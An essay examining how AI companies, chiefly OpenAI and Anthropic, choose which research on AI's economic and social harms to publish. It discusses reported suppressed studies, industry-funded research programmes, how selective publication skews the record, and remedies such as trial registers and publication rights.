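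OpenAI's economic research team studies how AI affects workers and companies, and some of its results could make people less willing to accept the company's products. Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises WIRED's report on the message. At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on job losses and preferred positive results, such as a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

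Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that WIRED saw. He wrote that he didn't want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A company that discovers a problem should try to fix it, and it can publish the discovery as well. Governments are responsible for some of the remedies for job losses, such as unemployment insurance, and they need the evidence to act.

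OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. The expansion doesn't contradict the complaint, because a larger team could publish more studies while releasing fewer unfavourable ones.

Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane was known for damage control, first for President Clinton and later for companies such as Airbnb. Research on the harm AI does to workers therefore came under an executive whose job includes persuading governments to trust OpenAI. An economist might soften a result without being asked.

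Miles Brundage, who left as OpenAI's head of policy research in October 2024, had earlier complained that so many people reviewed the company's work from so many angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". His complaint describes a slow and cautious company more than a dishonest one. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman had also rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

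Cunningham's message and Kwon's reply are good evidence that OpenAI's staff were arguing about what the team should publish, but neither contains a specific example of a result that OpenAI refused to release.

### Five studies that OpenAI reportedly dropped

The next report was more specific. On 30 April 2026 the New York Times published an essay on AI and work by the journalist Jasmine Sun. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, relays what several anonymous sources told her, which was that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

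- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT steers users' decisions about careers
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane answered on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." He presumably meant that OpenAI should study questions whose answers it can use. This is a reasonable objection to long-run forecasts, and Saunders agrees that they may be premature for such a new technology. It is much less convincing as an objection to studying career advice, because OpenAI could change the model if ChatGPT were steering young people away from jobs that suited them.

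Sun's report also gives a blunter explanation, that OpenAI won't release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Saunders attributes this first to her anonymous sources and later to Lehane, so it isn't clear who said it. Such a policy would hide the worst problems longest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how asbestos companies were among the first to notice that their product harmed workers' lungs, and how ExxonMobil's scientists accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s. Both industries kept quiet, and neither had a solution that would have preserved its profits.

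Sun says in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she spent two and a half months on the essay and interviewed more than 50 people. Lehane's answer supports the claim that OpenAI gave some kinds of research low priority. But only the anonymous sources support the claim about the five studies, and Saunders goes beyond their evidence by calling it suppression, since a study that an executive stopped in its first week would have no result to hide. OpenAI had already released some good news about the gender gap in September 2025, when its economists reported that the gap had largely closed among ChatGPT's users. Little was lost if the later study found the same, but readers were left with a misleading impression if it found that women were using ChatGPT for less valuable work.

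### OpenAI's programme for outside economists

On 8 June 2026, less than six weeks after Sun's essay, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to apply to its new Economic Research Exchange. Each project would receive $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use OpenAI's products. Some of the suggested questions, such as who isn't benefiting from AI and how AI affects students' career choices, are close to the subjects Lehane reportedly dropped, but the list doesn't mention the environment.

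Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three can be checked against a fairly clear standard, but a reviewer can always ask for more context, which Dean thought Gebru's paper lacked.

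The request for proposals doesn't say what happens if the two sides disagree, and leaves the binding terms to a later contract. A project must produce at least one written output, but a memo counts, so a researcher could meet the requirement without publishing anything. OpenAI's list of the first group, published that August, includes 14 researchers or teams, many from leading universities. Academics with secure jobs can complain publicly if a company blocks their work, but they may hesitate if they want its data for their next paper.

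OpenAI used more reassuring language in September, when it offered $5 million in grants for research on how AI affects teenagers. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that OpenAI would judge applications partly on whether a project could produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not. The criterion is good, but OpenAI still chooses who receives the money.

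### Anthropic's bad news about Claude

Anthropic has published results that were probably unwelcome to its sales staff. Saunders gives two examples. One, released in January 2026, is a study of people who let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. One user told the chatbot, "You made me do stupid things." The other study found that junior engineers who used an AI coding tool finished their tasks not much faster than those who didn't, and showed less understanding of the work when the researchers quizzed them.

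Saunders argues that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results. Some critics suspect a similar motive behind AI companies' warnings. Fortune (2026) quotes David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who dismissed predictions of an AI "job apocalypse" as "unhelpful marketing". David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. In *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) noted that some people thought the industry's warnings about dangerous AI were "galaxy brained marketing", meaning a sales tactic too subtle to be recognised as one. He was puzzled that such alarming statements didn't attract more attention.

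A finding that engineers learn less and save little time when they use AI gives employers a reason to buy less of a product on which Anthropic depends heavily. Publishing it is therefore better evidence of honesty than warnings about how powerful AI will become. A warning that AI will soon replace office workers, for example, may well help sales, because it implies that AI can do office work. How much better the evidence is depends on how much the finding reduced Anthropic's sales, and nobody outside the company seems to have measured that.

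Anthropic is also selective about what it publishes. Saunders notes that the results of an internal employee survey became public in April 2026 only because someone leaked them. The company's research on economics and society is now part of the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. According to New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026), which quotes Sun's essay, Clark also seemed to be taking over many of Dario Amodei's media appearances. So at both Anthropic and OpenAI, the person in charge of research on the harms of AI also speaks for the company.

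A true finding is just as useful even if the company published it to look honest. But readers who see one unfavourable result may wrongly assume that the company would have shown them any others.

### How selective publication misleads

Selective publication means releasing favourable findings more readily than unfavourable ones. Suppose a company runs ten studies of its product, five with favourable results and five with unfavourable ones. It publishes all five favourable studies and one unfavourable study. Readers see six studies, of which 83 per cent are favourable, when the true figure is 50 per cent. All six may be correct and honestly reported. The one unfavourable study makes the record more persuasive, because five favourable studies out of five might have made readers suspicious.

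Readers could correct for this if they knew how the company chose which studies to release. If they knew it released one unfavourable study in five, for example, they could count each published one as five. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely know how a company chooses, because they can't see its internal records.

If a product harms people and each of ten studies has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm, about two will miss it by chance. The company can publish only those two without falsifying anything.

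Most of the examples in *The Risks of Industry Influence* come from social media, which has a longer record than chatbots. Facebook employees published a study showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. The bans followed a rise in hate speech during the protests of 2020, but hate speech was already declining on every platform by then, so it might have fallen without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. They thought it more likely that the company had tried other measures than that its first attempt had worked, but they had no documents to confirm this.

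The choice of statistical standard can have a similar effect. In research on whether Facebook improves well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result if it had less than a 10 per cent probability of arising by chance. A later study with academics tested many possible effects of Facebook on the 2020 American election, and used a stricter method to allow for the number of tests. People who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of this result arising by chance was 1.5 per cent before the adjustment and 7.6 per cent after it, so the study treated the result as not significant. Adjusting for many tests is good practice, but the objection is that Meta's researchers had used an easier standard when looking for benefits.

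The paper argues for reform and is sometimes imprecise about details. It describes Gebru as fired for refusing to retract published work, although conference organisers were still considering her paper and Google says she resigned. The comparison with social media is also imperfect. Outsiders can't see how Facebook chooses what to show each user, but anyone can put a thousand questions to a chatbot and publish its answers. Outsiders are much less able to study what happens to people who use a chatbot every day for a year, so a company's own records matter most for that research.

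### Remedies and their weaknesses

Medical researchers faced the same problem with drug trials, and responded with public registers that list a trial before anyone knows its result. If the company in the example had registered its ten studies, readers would know that four were missing and would ask about them. They could also work out that the true share of favourable results was between 50 and 90 per cent.

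A register works badly if the company has already looked at the data. An AI company constantly records its users' behaviour, so it can analyse the data privately and register only the studies it expects to go well. Even an honest plan can change, and one of the studies of the 2020 election disclosed three dozen departures from its registered plan. Researchers later learned that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which the original papers didn't mention. A journal can refuse to print an unregistered study, but that doesn't deter a company that wants to keep the result secret, so only a law could make it register such a study.

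Outside researchers could bypass the company's choices if they had its data. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but it is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. The main objection is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. OpenAI said it would not share conversations with the Exchange's economists under any circumstances. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms, like those that hold American census records, where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. An independent board would decide who gets in.

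Outside researchers also depend on the company to supply the right data. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing project with Facebook, waited almost two years for data, then published several papers before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half the users whose political views were known. There was no sign that Facebook had done this deliberately. But the researchers had nothing to check the data against, and a company has little incentive to look for errors in research it does not welcome.

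A contractual right to publish would deal with the refusals more directly. OpenAI could give its outside economists a clause that allows the company 60 days to check a paper for private data and trade secrets, then lets them publish whatever they found. It could give its own staff the same right, but it would also need to exempt their papers from any non-disparagement clause.

One objection to a right to publish is that companies would start fewer awkward studies. Lehane reportedly stopped projects before they reached publication, and the right doesn't help researchers whose project is stopped before it produces a result. A company might also invite only economists whose earlier work suggests they will reach findings it likes. Even if those economists were entirely honest, the published record would still lean in the company's favour.

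Governments could go further and make companies release internal research after a set number of years, but that would discourage companies even more from looking for harm. Four Meta employees have told the US Congress that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children who used its virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose a milder rule requiring companies to disclose what experiments they had run, but not necessarily what they found. A company could comply without revealing a method, and regulators and journalists would at least know what to ask about.

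None of these rules helps when a company doesn't research a question in the first place, and somebody else has to pay for the work. The American government spent $267 million on grants for studying misinformation over the four years of the Biden administration, about $67 million a year. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of that went on building products, but 0.15 per cent would have matched the government's yearly grants.
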